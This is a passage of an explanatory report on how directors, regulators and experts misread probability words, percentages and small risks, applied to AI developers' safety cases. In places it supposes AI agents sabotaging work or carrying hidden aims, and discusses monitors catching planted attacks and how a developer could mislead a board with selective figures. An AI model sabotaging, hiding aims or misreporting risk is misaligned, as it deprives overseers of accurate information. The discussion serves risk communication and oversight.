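Rarity has the opposite effect. The review also cites Wallsten and colleagues (1986), who found that people read an expression as a lower probability when the event it describes is rare. A catastrophe caused by a misaligned model would be extremely severe and without precedent, so the two effects would push a reader's estimate in opposite directions. It is hard to predict which would be stronger, and the answer may differ between directors and between threats. When a summary table rates several catastrophes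 "very low", a reader may attach a different number to the words in each row.

### "A small chance" and "unlikely" lead to different decisions

Two phrases can describe the same probability but draw attention to different outcomes, a property psychologists call directionality. "There is a small chance that the agent will sabotage its work" draws attention to the sabotage, while "it is unlikely that the agent will sabotage its work" draws attention to its absence.

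The wording of a probability can change what people decide. In an experiment by Teigen and Brun, which Wintle and colleagues describe, some participants read that there was "some possibility" that a medical treatment would work, and others read that its success was "quite uncertain". A control group had given these two phrases the same numerical probability, but almost three times as many people endorsed the treatment when they read "some possibility".

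The University of Tokyo's *What's the chance of that?* describes a related experiment that Honda, Kumazaki and Ueda reported in November 2026. In it, 138 people, 48 of them with autism, advised a friend on whether to pay for an expensive migraine treatment. Some participants mostly followed the probability they inferred from the doctor's words, some were swayed more by whether the wording was positive or negative, and some relied on both. Two directors could therefore agree on what probability "unlikely" stands for and still vote differently because of how the sentence is phrased. The sample was small, though, and participants considered the chance of a good outcome rather than a terrible one.

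*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) reports another two experiments, which found that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than a probability, while numbers convey the probability more clearly. A board that reads "unlikely" may therefore read it as advice ("you needn't worry about this") as well as an estimate. Kent had noticed the same problem. He wrote that a 30% chance of something important being true is highly significant, but that a reader told it is "improbable" will probably dismiss it.

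Anthropic's phrase "very low but not negligible" gives readers both a reason to set the risk aside ("very low") and a reason not to ("not negligible"). It could reassure one director and alarm another without either having misread the report.

### Vague words protect the writer

Kent suspected that analysts liked phrases such as "serious possibility" because these phrases seem to convey a definite meaning while relieving the writer of responsibility for it. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2025) reports two experiments that tested a version of this idea. The *American Economic Review* is publishing the paper, according to *Confirmed* (Dizikes, 2026).

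In one experiment, 500 senders knew the chance of drawing a red ball from a box, and each sent a message to a receiver who had to guess that chance. Senders could use a number or choose a phrase such as "it is probable". When they earned more if the receiver guessed correctly, only 14% preferred words. When they earned more if the receiver guessed high, or if the receiver guessed low, the share who preferred words rose by 25 percentage points.

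In the other experiment, academic researchers told government policymakers how large an effect a study had found. Of the researchers, 13% preferred words when they were paid for accuracy, and this share rose by 29 percentage points when they were paid to make the effect seem large. The policymakers' estimates were 22% higher when the researchers had a reason to exaggerate.

Thaler and colleagues attribute this to a wish for plausible deniability. If the true chance is 57%, a sender who writes "66%" has lied, but one who writes "probable" can defend the word. In the red-ball experiment, telling receivers what their senders stood to gain helped only a little, and they still didn't discount the messages enough.

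An AI developer that wants to release a model gains if the board or a regulator believes the risk is small, so it has an incentive to choose words that give that impression. But a developer may also write "very low" because it doesn't know the number, and a reader can't tell from the words alone which reason applies.

Writers can abuse numerical ranges in the same way. When Thaler and colleagues let senders choose between an exact number and a range ten points wide, those with a reason to persuade were 30 percentage points more likely than other senders to choose the range. But a range still commits the writer to a limit, so others can check later whether the estimate was reasonable.

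Vague wording may also protect a writer less than it appears to. Collins and Mandel found that when forecasters gave a low probability to an event that then happened, they kept more credibility if they had used a number than if they had used words. When the event did not happen, they kept more credibility if they had used words. A developer that expects to be right may therefore prefer "very unlikely", but would probably regret that choice after a disaster.

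### Printing the number beside the word

The usual remedy is to tell readers what the words mean, and the placement of the definitions matters a great deal. Wintle and colleagues divided participants into four groups. One group saw only the words. A second could click a link to a table of definitions, and a third could see the definition by moving the cursor over the word. The last group saw the official range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)".

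Participants then gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the authors could mean, along with a best estimate. Wintle and colleagues measured how much each participant's range overlapped with the official one. For example, a range of 1–15% for "very unlikely" shares 10 percentage points with the official range of 5–20%. The two ranges together cover 19 points, so the overlap is 10/19, or 53%.

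| What readers saw | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 32% | 59% |
| Words, with a link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| Words, with a definition under the cursor | 40% | 65% |
| Words, with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The table of definitions helped little, mainly because people didn't look at it. Fewer than half of those who had the link clicked on it, and those who did looked up only about two of the eight statements. Participants in Budescu and colleagues' international study also rarely used the linked table, opening it only about one time in eight. Average overlap in that study was 19% with the link and 34% with ranges in brackets.

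Knowing a scale isn't enough either. The University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words* reports that NATO officers who knew Kent's table did not use it when interpreting his phrases.

Participants with the range in front of them only had to copy it, so their answers don't show that they understood it. Still, it would be an improvement if every director on a board had the same range in mind. It is more worrying that 18% of the best estimates fell outside a range printed in the same sentence. Wintle and colleagues also tested volunteers who had signed up to hear about a research project, and directors may be more careful or more hurried.

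Half of the participants didn't click on a link in an eight-question survey, so few directors are likely to search a 186-page report for a definition. This is a strong reason for an AI developer not to define "very low" only in an appendix.

Copying the official range into the brackets would still leave the risk too vague. "Remote chance (0–5%)" covers both 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. In advice for an IPCC (2016) meeting on communication, Budescu recommended letting authors print a narrower range where the evidence supports it. A safety report would need to go further and print the developer's own estimate, for example "very unlikely (between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 5,000 a year)". It should give both ends of the range, because Wintle and colleagues cite work by Harris and colleagues in which readers stayed closer to the intended meaning of "unlikely" when they saw "0–33%" than when they saw "<33%".

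Another possible remedy is to define words the way most people already use them. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* describes an open dataset of more than 150,000 judgements from over 5,000 quiz takers, who put numbers on phrases and compared them in pairs. But average readings of extreme words tend towards the middle, so a scale built from them would have even less room for very small chances. Wintle and colleagues suggest reserving some words for the most extreme ranges, such as 0–1%, though they warn that people may struggle to remember or distinguish more than seven categories.

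A number also helps when an AI model drafts or summarises the report, since the model may otherwise have to turn words into numbers or numbers into words. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 language models to put numbers on 11 expressions. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but gave most of them, including "unlikely", somewhat higher probabilities than people did. They put "possible" at about 51% on average, compared with 37% for people. In another test, each model turned a number into a phrase and later converted the phrase back. For most models the final number was reasonably close to the original, but a few did no better than chance.

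### Do the words change decisions?

Most of these experiments measured what people thought a word meant, rather than how they acted on it. To study decisions, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, gave 200 people in Britain lottery tickets that could win £2 and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Half of the materials gave the chance of winning in IPCC phrases and half in percentages, and each participant saw only one kind.

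People valued lottery tickets less when the chance of winning was given in words rather than numbers, provided that chance was medium or high. Even participants who translated the words into the intended numbers did this. Bodenberger and Thommes attribute it to a dislike of ambiguity, because someone who reads "likely" as 75% still can't be sure the writer meant that.

They found no such difference when the chance of winning was low, and residual risks are nearly always low. Their participants also stood to gain a small prize, whereas a board wants to avoid a very large loss. The experiment is therefore a good reason to give managers numbers for everyday forecasts, but weak evidence about how directors would respond to "very unlikely" in a safety case.

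### The case for words

Words come more naturally than numbers to most speakers, which is an advantage. Bodenberger and Thommes conclude from earlier research that people generally like to express probabilities in words but receive them as numbers. Some readers prefer words, though, and Budescu gave this variation among readers as one reason for the IPCC to print both.

The stronger argument for words is that they avoid false precision. If a specialist has only a rough sense that sabotage is improbable, writing "0.3%" implies a calculation that nobody has made. *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?* reports three experiments on when people choose words. Participants used numbers more often for uncertainty that came from known frequencies. They chose words when they were unsure of their own knowledge, or of how someone or something was disposed to behave. Doubts about misalignment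 are mostly of these last two kinds, so it isn't surprising that safety specialists write "unlikely".

But the preference for words was much weaker when the numbers were equally imprecise. People therefore preferred words largely because they leave room for doubt, which a wide numerical range such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100" also does.

Organisations that dislike numbers can get used to them. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that put numbers beside its likelihood words from 2004 to 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Analysts resisted at first, partly because they feared that readers would take their judgements for scientific measurements. They got used to the numbers over time, and the unit paid closer attention to the judgements behind them. The unit's scale went up in tenths, so an AI developer would need much smaller fractions to express residual risk.

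## How do people misread percentages, ratios and very small probabilities?

A number such as "1 in 5,000 a year" is clearer than "very unlikely", but people also misread numbers, often in predictable ways. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have tested how patients, students and paid volunteers understand the chance of a disease or side effect.

Writers commonly give a percentage without stating what it is a percentage of. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids for patients, criticises the sentence "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" for this omission. It recommends "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes", which specifies the group and the period. In a safety report, "a 1% chance of sabotage" is similarly unclear. It could mean that the model sabotages 1 in 100 sessions,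 that there is a 1 in 100 chance it will ever attempt sabotage, or that there is a 1 in 100 chance of serious damage this year. At a company that runs 1,000 sessions a day, the first reading means about ten acts of sabotage a day.

### "Halves the risk"

In October 1995, Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that a newer type of contraceptive pill doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. This was true, as about 1 in 7,000 women a year had such a clot on the older pills and about 2 in 7,000 on the newer ones. But many women heard only that the risk had doubled, and stopped taking the pill, even though pregnancy raises the risk of clots by more than the newer pills did. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues later cited an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year.

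"Doubled" describes a relative increase in risk, like the 50% increase in Anthropic's February report. The absolute increase from the newer pill was 1 in 7,000, and a woman needed that figure to decide whether the pill was worth the added risk.

Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* summarises Akl and colleagues' 2011 review of 35 studies. In its example, a drug lowers the chance of a hip fracture over three years from 10% to 5%. This effect can be described as a 50% cut in risk, as preventing fractures in 5% of patients, or as preventing one fracture for every 20 patients who take the drug. People understood the first two versions about equally well, but they thought the relative figure (50%) described a larger benefit and found it more persuasive. The difference in persuasiveness was 0.66 standard deviations, which means roughly that someone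 who reads the relative figure will be more persuaded than someone who reads the absolute figure (5%) about 68% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

None of the 35 studies involved policy makers, and none measured what people did afterwards. A newer review, *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025), finds strong evidence that relative figures make a treatment seem more effective, and moderate to strong evidence that they have more influence on what people intend to do.

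Suppose a developer tells its board that a new safeguard halves the yearly risk of an AI agent seriously damaging the company's systems. The safeguard costs $1 million a year. If the risk falls from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100, the company pays $100 million for each incident it can expect to prevent. If the risk falls from 2 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000,000, it pays $1 trillion per incident. "Halves the risk" describes both cases equally well. In the first case, the phrase could also make the board complacent about the remaining 1 in 100 risk, which may still be too high.

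The usual remedy is to give the risk before and after, but the wording still makes some difference. Benda and colleagues found moderate evidence that people worry less about a side effect when told that it affects 3 more people in 100, on top of the usual 10, than when told that the number rises from 10 in 100 to 13 in 100. A developer could print both risks and the difference between them, so that readers don't depend on one version.

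Relative figures are still useful. *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation of Absolute Risk* notes that a treatment's relative effect tends to vary less between groups of patients than its absolute effect. An AI developer may be in a similar position. It can plant harmful actions, find that a safeguard stops half of them, and still have little idea how often a model would attempt such actions by itself. The developer could then fairly write that the safeguard roughly halves a risk that was probably between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 a year. But giving a safeguard's benefits in relative terms and its drawbacks in absolute ones ("halves the risk of sabotage, and delays only 1% of tasks") would be unfair, because readers can't compare the two figures.

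### "1,286 in 10,000" and "1 in 20"

People sometimes pay too much attention to the first number in a ratio and too little to the second. When Yamagishi (1997) asked students to rate how risky various causes of death were, they rated cancer as riskier if they read that it kills 1,286 people in 10,000 than if they read 24.14 people in 100, although the second rate is almost twice as high.

A similar mistake affects choices. In an experiment by Kirkpatrick and Epstein, people could win by drawing a red jelly bean from either of two trays, one with 3 red beans out of 10 and the other with 30 out of 100. The chances were equal, but people tended to prefer the tray with 100 beans.

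The evidence is less consistent than these famous examples suggest. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, reviewed 161 articles on how people respond to single probabilities. They judged the evidence on the effect of changing denominators insufficient, because several other experiments found little or no effect. Yamagishi's figure of "24.14 people" may also have been harder to picture.

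In many experiments, people judge "1 in 20" to be more likely than "5 in 100". Pighin and colleagues named this the 1-in-X effect in 2011, and some researchers then advised doctors to avoid the "1 in X" format. The effect seems to contradict Yamagishi's finding, because people who looked mainly at the first number would judge "5 in 100" to be more likely.

People tend to judge an event more likely when its probability is written as "1 in 12" than when it is written as "10 in 120". Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues (2014), in *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon*, retested this effect in five experiments, and in three of them the difference was not statistically significant. They then combined their results with the original ones, for a total of 11 comparisons and 1,131 participants, and found a real but modest effect of 0.42 standard deviations. At that size, someone who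 reads "1 in 12" will judge the event more likely than someone who reads "10 in 120" roughly 62% of the time. Ancker and colleagues call the evidence for the effect strong, with 16 of 22 findings in favour. *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates* reports the effect outside medicine, for figures on immigration.

The format of a probability can influence decisions about real money. In Pighin, Bogani and colleagues' *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices* (2023), British volunteers received £1 and could either give up 5p or enter a lottery with a 5% chance of losing the whole pound, so both options cost the same on average. In three experiments that measured only this choice, the share who entered the lottery was 15 to 21 percentage points lower when the chance was written as "1 in 20" rather than "5 in 100", although the smallest difference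 was not quite statistically significant.

Pighin and colleagues then made the lottery the better deal by raising the certain loss. At 6p, 55% of people entered the lottery with "1 in 20" and 73% with "5 in 100". At 7p, about seven in ten entered with either format. If directors behave the same way, the format would make little difference to an obvious decision but could change a close one.

Researchers have no settled explanation for the 1-in-X effect. One suggestion is that people find it easy to picture a single case. Researchers also don't know when the effect will outweigh the opposite tendency to focus on a large first number, so a developer can't choose a format that is certain to be neutral.

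A safety case can make risks easier to compare by using one denominator throughout. In "1 in 1,900" and "1 in 14,000", the larger number stands for the smaller risk, and readers need some effort to see how far apart the two risks are. They are much easier to compare as "53 in 100,000" and "7 in 100,000". *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, a review by Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), found strong evidence that people calculate differences more easily from rates per 100 or 1,000 than from percentages or "1 in X". *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population*, a review of earlier research, also reports that a shared denominator makes comparison easier and that people understand round numbers better.

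### One in a million compared with what?

Residual risks are often far smaller than 5%, and many people barely respond to differences between such small numbers. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told people the chance of a serious accident at a chemical plant and asked them to judge how safe the plant was. Without good comparisons, people hardly distinguished a chance of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in 1,000,000, a tenfold difference.

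Kunreuther and colleagues explain this with the psychologist Christopher Hsee's idea of evaluability, which is that people find a number hard to judge by itself if they don't know what range is normal. Most people know that 35°C is a hot day because they have felt hot and cold days, but few have similar experience to help them judge whether a probability of 1 in 100,000 is high or low.

People can struggle to tell whether a percentage represents a high or low risk. *Responses to provision of personalised cancer risk information* describes interviews in which researchers showed members of the public their own ten-year risk of breast or colon cancer. Almost everyone thought their risk was low. One man over 60 was relieved by the low number, then asked, "is it a low number?" Asked what would count as a high risk, participants gave answers from 0.5% to 60%, and over half were unclear about why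 they had chosen their figure.

Members of a board might likewise all agree that a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year sounds small, but disagree widely about how large it would have to be before they refused it.

In the chemical plant experiments, people needed fairly detailed context before they could tell small probabilities apart. Kunreuther and colleagues recommend comparing a risk with other situations of similar probability, so that readers can draw on their own feelings about those situations. For example, a safety case could compare a risk of similar size with an American's chance of dying on the roads in a given year, which is roughly 1 in 9,000.

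Comparisons with familiar risks can mislead. A director might accept a 1 in 20,000 chance of an AI catastrophe because it is lower than the chance of dying on the roads. But a fatal road accident usually kills one or two people, while a catastrophe could kill thousands. The comparison helps readers understand only the likelihood, so the report has to describe the severity separately. The developer also chooses the comparison and has a reason to choose a reassuring one.

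Some people treat a very small risk as zero, while others give it a great deal of weight. When Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012), in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, asked people how much they would pay for insurance against an unlikely loss, many would pay nothing and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probability was ambiguous, the amount depended much more on how worried people were than on how likely they thought the loss was. Making the loss 1,000 times as likely had almost no effect on what they would pay.

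Sunstein and Zeckhauser argue in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* that a vivid, frightening outcome can make people neglect its probability. They describe experiments in which people put nearly the same value on removing a risk even when its probability differed by a factor of 20 or more. If directors react the same way to the frightening prospect of a catastrophe caused by a misaligned AI system, they may give a developer little credit for making its models ten times safer and object little if it lets the risk grow tenfold.

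### Small risks add up

A small risk can become a large one over time, as the earlier example of a 1 in 100 yearly risk showed. The chance of avoiding an accident is 99% for one year and about 90.4% for ten years (0.99 to the power of 10), which leaves a 9.6% chance of at least one accident in ten years. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one accident is 26%.

Adding up a yearly risk of 1% over ten years gives 10%, which is close to the true figure of about 9.6%. The shortcut fails when the risks are larger. At 10% a year, adding gives 100%, which would make an accident within ten years certain, but the true figure is about 65%.

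AI agents can accumulate risk much faster than a chemical plant because they run so many sessions. If each session has a one in a million chance of causing serious harm, a company that runs a million sessions has about a 63% chance of at least one such event. A report that gives only the risk per session could therefore be accurate and still mislead a board.

These calculations assume that the risk stays the same and that each year or session is independent of the others. Neither assumption is reliable for AI. If the main uncertainty is whether a model has a hidden aim at all, sessions with that model share the uncertainty, and the total risk may be much lower than calculated. But the yearly risk may rise as models become more capable. A yearly risk that starts at 0.1% and doubles every year adds up to about 3% over five years, compared with 0.5% if it stays level.

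Stating the total risk over a longer period can change people's minds. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978) told some people the tiny chance of a serious car accident on a single trip, and others the chance over a lifetime of driving, which was about one in three for a disabling injury. Of those who saw the lifetime figures, 39% expected to use seat belts more, compared with 10% of those who saw the single-trip figures.

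Ancker and colleagues nevertheless rate the evidence on stating risk over longer periods as weak. They found only one experiment on how the period affects perceptions of health risk. In it, people thought heart disease was more likely when shown their lifetime risk than when shown their ten-year risk. The lifetime number was higher, so people may simply have responded to the larger number. That isn't really a mistake, but it doesn't show that they understood how yearly risks add up.

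A long period can also make a risk seem smaller. In another experiment that Ancker and colleagues describe, people felt less threatened by a "1 in X" risk, and less inclined to act on it, when they also read that it meant one case every 3,500 years. Adding a shorter interval had no effect. The choice of period can therefore make the same risk look larger or smaller. The fairest choice is probably the period covered by the decision. If a company plans to use a model for 18 months, its board should see the risk over 18 months as well as the yearly figure.

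### Most positive tests can be wrong

People find it especially hard to combine a test result with a base rate, which is how common a condition is in the group being tested. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) used a problem about breast cancer screening. In the problem, 1% of women in a group have breast cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of women who have it and 9.6% of women who don't. Participants had to estimate how likely a woman who tests positive is to have cancer.

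Many people give an answer near 80%. They confuse the chance of a positive test if a woman has cancer with the chance of cancer if she has a positive test. The right answer is about 8%, which is easier to see if one counts 1,000 women:

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 8 | 95 | 103 |
| Negative test | 2 | 895 | 897 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Of the 103 women who test positive for cancer, only 8 have it. The test misses few cancers, but healthy women so outnumber women with cancer that even a modest error rate produces 95 false alarms. An AI monitor that looks for rare sabotage has the same problem.

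Counts of this kind are called natural frequencies. Because they all come from one group, they already include the base rate, and the reader only has to divide 8 by 103. In Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's experiment, people solved 16% of such problems when they saw percentages and 46% when they saw natural frequencies.

Later research found a similar improvement but a much lower rate of success. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, presented a meta-analysis of twenty years of experiments, which they published in full in 2017. On average, 4% of people found the right answer when the problem was stated in probabilities and 24% when it was stated in natural frequencies, so about three-quarters still failed with the better format.

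Weber, Binder and Krauss, in *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2019), studied the mistakes people make when they are given natural frequencies (counts of cases). Many converted the counts back into probabilities and then got stuck on the harder calculation, perhaps because school had taught them to treat such problems that way.

People also do worse when the numbers are unfamiliar. *Evidencing How Experience and Problem Format Affect Probabilistic Reasoning Through Interaction Analysis* reports that when the data matched participants' experience, 39% answered correctly with frequencies and 14% with probabilities. When the data did not match, 9% answered correctly with frequencies and 2% with probabilities. Few directors have experience of how often an AI agent attempts sabotage, so the lower figures may better predict how well they would interpret such numbers.

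*Do Different Mental Models Influence Cybersecurity Behavior?*, one of the few experiments on a computing problem, found no benefit from natural frequencies. About 14.5% of people answered a similar question about internet security correctly in either format. The question asked only "what is the likelihood", and the researchers marked replies such as "not likely", which some people gave, as wrong. The result may therefore reflect the question's wording more than the effect of natural frequencies, but it is a reason not to assume that a format that works in medicine will work for AI.

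The format of a statistic also affects how accurate people think a test is. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* reports a trial with 329 participants. They found natural frequencies easier to understand than likelihood ratios, which express how much a result should change the odds, but they rated the same test as more accurate when they saw likelihood ratios. A company could therefore make its monitor look more accurate by reporting likelihood ratios, even though readers find them harder to understand.

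All these experiments asked people to work out the answer. A safety report can instead give the counts and then state the conclusion, for example "Of the 103 women who test positive, 8 have cancer." A director would still have to understand that sentence, but would not have to do the calculation.

### "99% safe" or "1% unsafe"

A 1% chance of failure is a 99% chance of success, but people don't always respond to the two in the same way. Psychologists call this gain and loss framing. Ancker and colleagues found moderate evidence that people think a bad outcome is more likely when they read the chance that it will happen rather than the chance that it won't. There is strong evidence that framing also changes what people say they would do. For example, they are more willing to choose a treatment when told that 90% of patients survive it than when told that it kills 10%.

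The format used to present a risk doesn't always have a large effect on how people judge it. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, about 2,200 people saw someone's risk of dying from the disease in one of five formats. Those who saw a scale that emphasised survival rated the likelihood of death at 2.55 on average, compared with 2.90 for those who read only text. Format accounted for less than 1% of the variation in these ratings and had no clear effect on how worried people felt.

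Framing may matter even less for very small risks. *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* reports an experiment in which negative wording made side effects seem more likely in three of four imagined cases. The difference was larger when side effects were more common. In a later experiment, framing had no significant effect on how likely people thought side effects were. The evidence on rare side effects is poor because two of the risks were 0.1% and 0.01%, but people could answer only in whole percentages.

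Much larger differences appear when writers change the framing and also switch from absolute to relative risk. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better than talking about change in risk* describes an experiment in which family doctors imagined being a patient who could take a drug for ten years. Sixty-eight percent said yes when they read that it would cut their risk of death from heart disease by 50%, but only 18% did when they read that it would raise their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%. Both descriptions can fit the same drug, since a fall in risk from 2% to 1% is a 50% cut. The experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes, but the much weaker results for framing alone suggest that the relative figure caused most of the difference.

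The obvious way to counter framing is to give both outcomes, as in "of 1,000 planted attacks, the monitor stopped 990 and missed 10". Pighin and colleagues also cite experiments in which icon arrays reduced the effect of framing. These are grids of small figures that show the affected and unaffected cases together.

"99% safe" is also ambiguous, because the 99% could refer to different things. It could mean that a monitor catches 99% of attacks, in which case 100 out of 10,000 attacks get through. It could also mean that 99% of sessions are free of attacks, in which case a company with a million sessions has 10,000 that contain attacks.

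### Would better mathematicians make fewer mistakes?

Numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, helps with some of these problems. Chapman and Liu's *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (2009) reports a study of 342 college students in which natural frequencies, a format meant to make the calculation easy, improved performance mainly among students who were already good with numbers.

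Numeracy also affects how large a risk seems. In the COVID-19 experiment, more numerate people saw less risk. The correlation was clear (−0.32), but numeracy accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in perceived risk. Other biases seem not to depend on numeracy. Sirota and colleagues found that the 1-in-X effect was about equally strong in people with high and low numeracy, and in people with high and low scores on a test of careful reasoning.

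This pattern makes sense if numeracy helps people calculate but has less effect on their first impression of a number. A former banker on a company's board could probably work out that a 1% yearly risk comes to almost 10% over ten years, but that skill doesn't help them judge whether a 1 in 100,000 chance of sabotage is worrying.

Numerate people can also use their skill selectively. In *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, people interpreted data about crime and about a skin rash. Higher numeracy helped more when the data supported what they already believed. An executive who wants to release a model may therefore check an alarming figure carefully and let a reassuring one pass, even if they are good with numbers.

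## Do experts and senior officials read risk better than the public?

Most of the people in these experiments were students, patients or paid volunteers. Directors and regulators usually have more education and far more experience of serious decisions, but senior people misread risk too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed among themselves that the plan had about a 30% chance of success. Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount that the Chiefs told President Kennedy only that it had "a fair chance of success". The officer who wrote the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

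### Doctors and test results

Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences*, gave 48 German doctors four problems like the breast cancer one. In each, the doctors estimated how likely a patient with a positive test was to have the disease. They answered correctly in 10% of cases when they saw probabilities and in 46% when they saw natural frequencies. The students in Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's earlier experiment had done at least as well on similar problems, so an average of 14 years in practice seems to have given the doctors no advantage.

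*How to Improve the Diagnostic Inferences of Medical Experts* (Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, 2004) gives a fuller account, which includes a 59-year-old clinic director whose results were typical. On the breast cancer problem, he added two percentages together and got 90%, when the right answer was about 8%. On the second problem, about a test he had performed himself, he dismissed the base rate as irrelevant. When the third problem used natural frequencies, he said, "But that's so easy," and correctly worked out that 15 of 315 people with a positive test would have bowel cancer.

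Medical students did slightly better than the doctors on the same problems. Students who had heard of Bayes' rule, the formula for solving such problems, did little better than those who had not, answering correctly in 49% of cases compared with 47%.

Similar mistakes occur outside experiments. One of the researchers visited 20 German health centres as a client and asked what a positive HIV test would mean for a heterosexual man in no known risk group. Fifteen of the 20 counsellors said it would be 99.9% or 100% certain that he had the virus. The true figure was about 50%, because out of 10,000 such men, about one has the virus and tests positive, and about one tests positive without having it. Explaining this test was part of the counsellors' job, and an error could have terrible consequences for a client.

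### True figures that answer the wrong question

A clearer format doesn't help if the figure is irrelevant. Suppose everyone in a group of patients dies of cancer at 70. If doctors diagnose them at 67, when symptoms appear, none of them is alive five years later, so the five-year survival rate is 0%. If screening finds the cancer at 60, the rate is 100%, even though nobody lives any longer.

Wegwarth, Schwartz and colleagues (2012), in *Do Physicians Understand Cancer Screening Statistics?*, asked 412 American primary care doctors about two imaginary screening tests. One raised five-year survival from 68% to 99%, and 69% of the doctors said they would definitely recommend it. The other cut cancer deaths from 2 to 1.6 per 1,000 people, and only 23% said they would definitely recommend it. Better survival doesn't prove that screening saves lives, so only the second result was evidence that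 a test did.

The size of the numbers may explain part of this difference, since a rise of 31 percentage points looks more impressive than a fall of 0.4 in 1,000. But many doctors also misunderstood what the figures could prove. When Wegwarth and colleagues asked them directly, 76% said better survival proves that screening saves lives, almost as many as the 81% who said this of lower mortality.

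Survival rates can also rise because screening finds cancers that would never have caused harm. An AI developer could mislead its board in a similar way without writing anything false. Suppose a company's AI agents cause ten serious incidents a month, and staff contain four of them before they do any damage. The company then installs a more sensitive monitor, which also flags 20 incidents a month that would have done no damage. It can now report that it contains 24 of 30 incidents, or 80%, up from 40%. But the board needs to know that six incidents a month still cause damage.

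### Lawyers and judges

Courts are a useful comparison for boards because they regularly ask people without scientific training to act on technical evidence. In *Communicating Statistical DNA Evidence* (2003), Lindsey, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave realistic rape case files to 127 advanced law students and 27 legal professionals in Germany. In each case, an expert testified that the defendant's DNA matched a sample from the crime scene and that only one person in a million had this DNA profile. The expert also said how often laboratories report a match by mistake.

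These mistakes matter much more than the one-in-a-million figure suggests. In a population of 10 million, about ten people would have the profile, but Lindsey and colleagues calculate that laboratory errors could produce about 30,000 false matches if everyone took the test. Without other evidence against them, a person who matches would therefore have only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of really having the profile.

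Only one student and a few of the professionals could work out the correct chance when the expert gave probabilities. When the expert gave natural frequencies, 40 to 50% of the students and 70 to 75% of the professionals could. The professionals' lead suggests that experience may help once the numbers are in a usable form, though the study included only 27 professionals. Participants were also one and a half to two times as likely to vote guilty when the expert used probabilities.

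Each participant read one case in each format. Half saw the natural frequencies first but still couldn't solve the probability version that immediately followed. Offering some of the students bonuses for correct answers didn't help either.

People often misread DNA evidence in the same way as a positive cancer test, by taking the chance that an innocent person would match for the chance that a person who matches is innocent. Lawyers call this the prosecutor's fallacy, and a safety case can invite the same error. If a developer writes that its tests would have a 95% chance of finding a hidden aim, a director may conclude from a clean result that there is a 95% chance the model has no hidden aim. The right conclusion depends on how likely a hidden aim was before the tests. If that chance was 50%, a clean result lowers it to about 5%. If it was 1%, a clean result lowers it to about 1 in 2,000.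 (This assumes that the tests never raise a false alarm.)

Directors also have to judge whether an expert's reasoning is sound. De Roo, Stevens and de Poot (2025), in *The impact of institutional authority on forensic evidence evaluation*, tested this on 133 Dutch judges, defence lawyers and prosecutors. Each read two forensic reports, one sound and one with unsupported claims and two instances of the prosecutor's fallacy. Half rated the sound report as reliable, and 44% rated the unsound one as reliable. The average ratings did not differ significantly. Participants criticised the reasoning more often in the unsound reports (32%, compared with 15% for the sound ones), but hardly any identified the prosecutor's fallacy.

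The reports carried the logo of the Netherlands Forensic Institute, the police or an institute the researchers had invented. Participants who remembered which logo they had seen rated reports from the well-known forensic institute 3.4 out of 5 for reliability, compared with 2.9 for reports from the invented one. It is reasonable to trust an organisation with a good record, but in this experiment the logo had nothing to do with the quality of the reasoning. A board might likewise be too lenient with a weak safety case from a famous AI developer or evaluator. More experience may make this worse, since participants who had worked longer in criminal law rated both the sound and the unsound reports as more reliable.

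Legal professionals do better when they only have to understand a conclusion. In *The interpretation of forensic conclusions by criminal justice professionals*, 269 police officers, lawyers, judges and others read fingerprint reports and correctly answered about three-quarters of the questions about what the reports meant. Getting about a quarter wrong is still a high error rate for people whose decisions can send someone to prison.

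### Security officials and numbers

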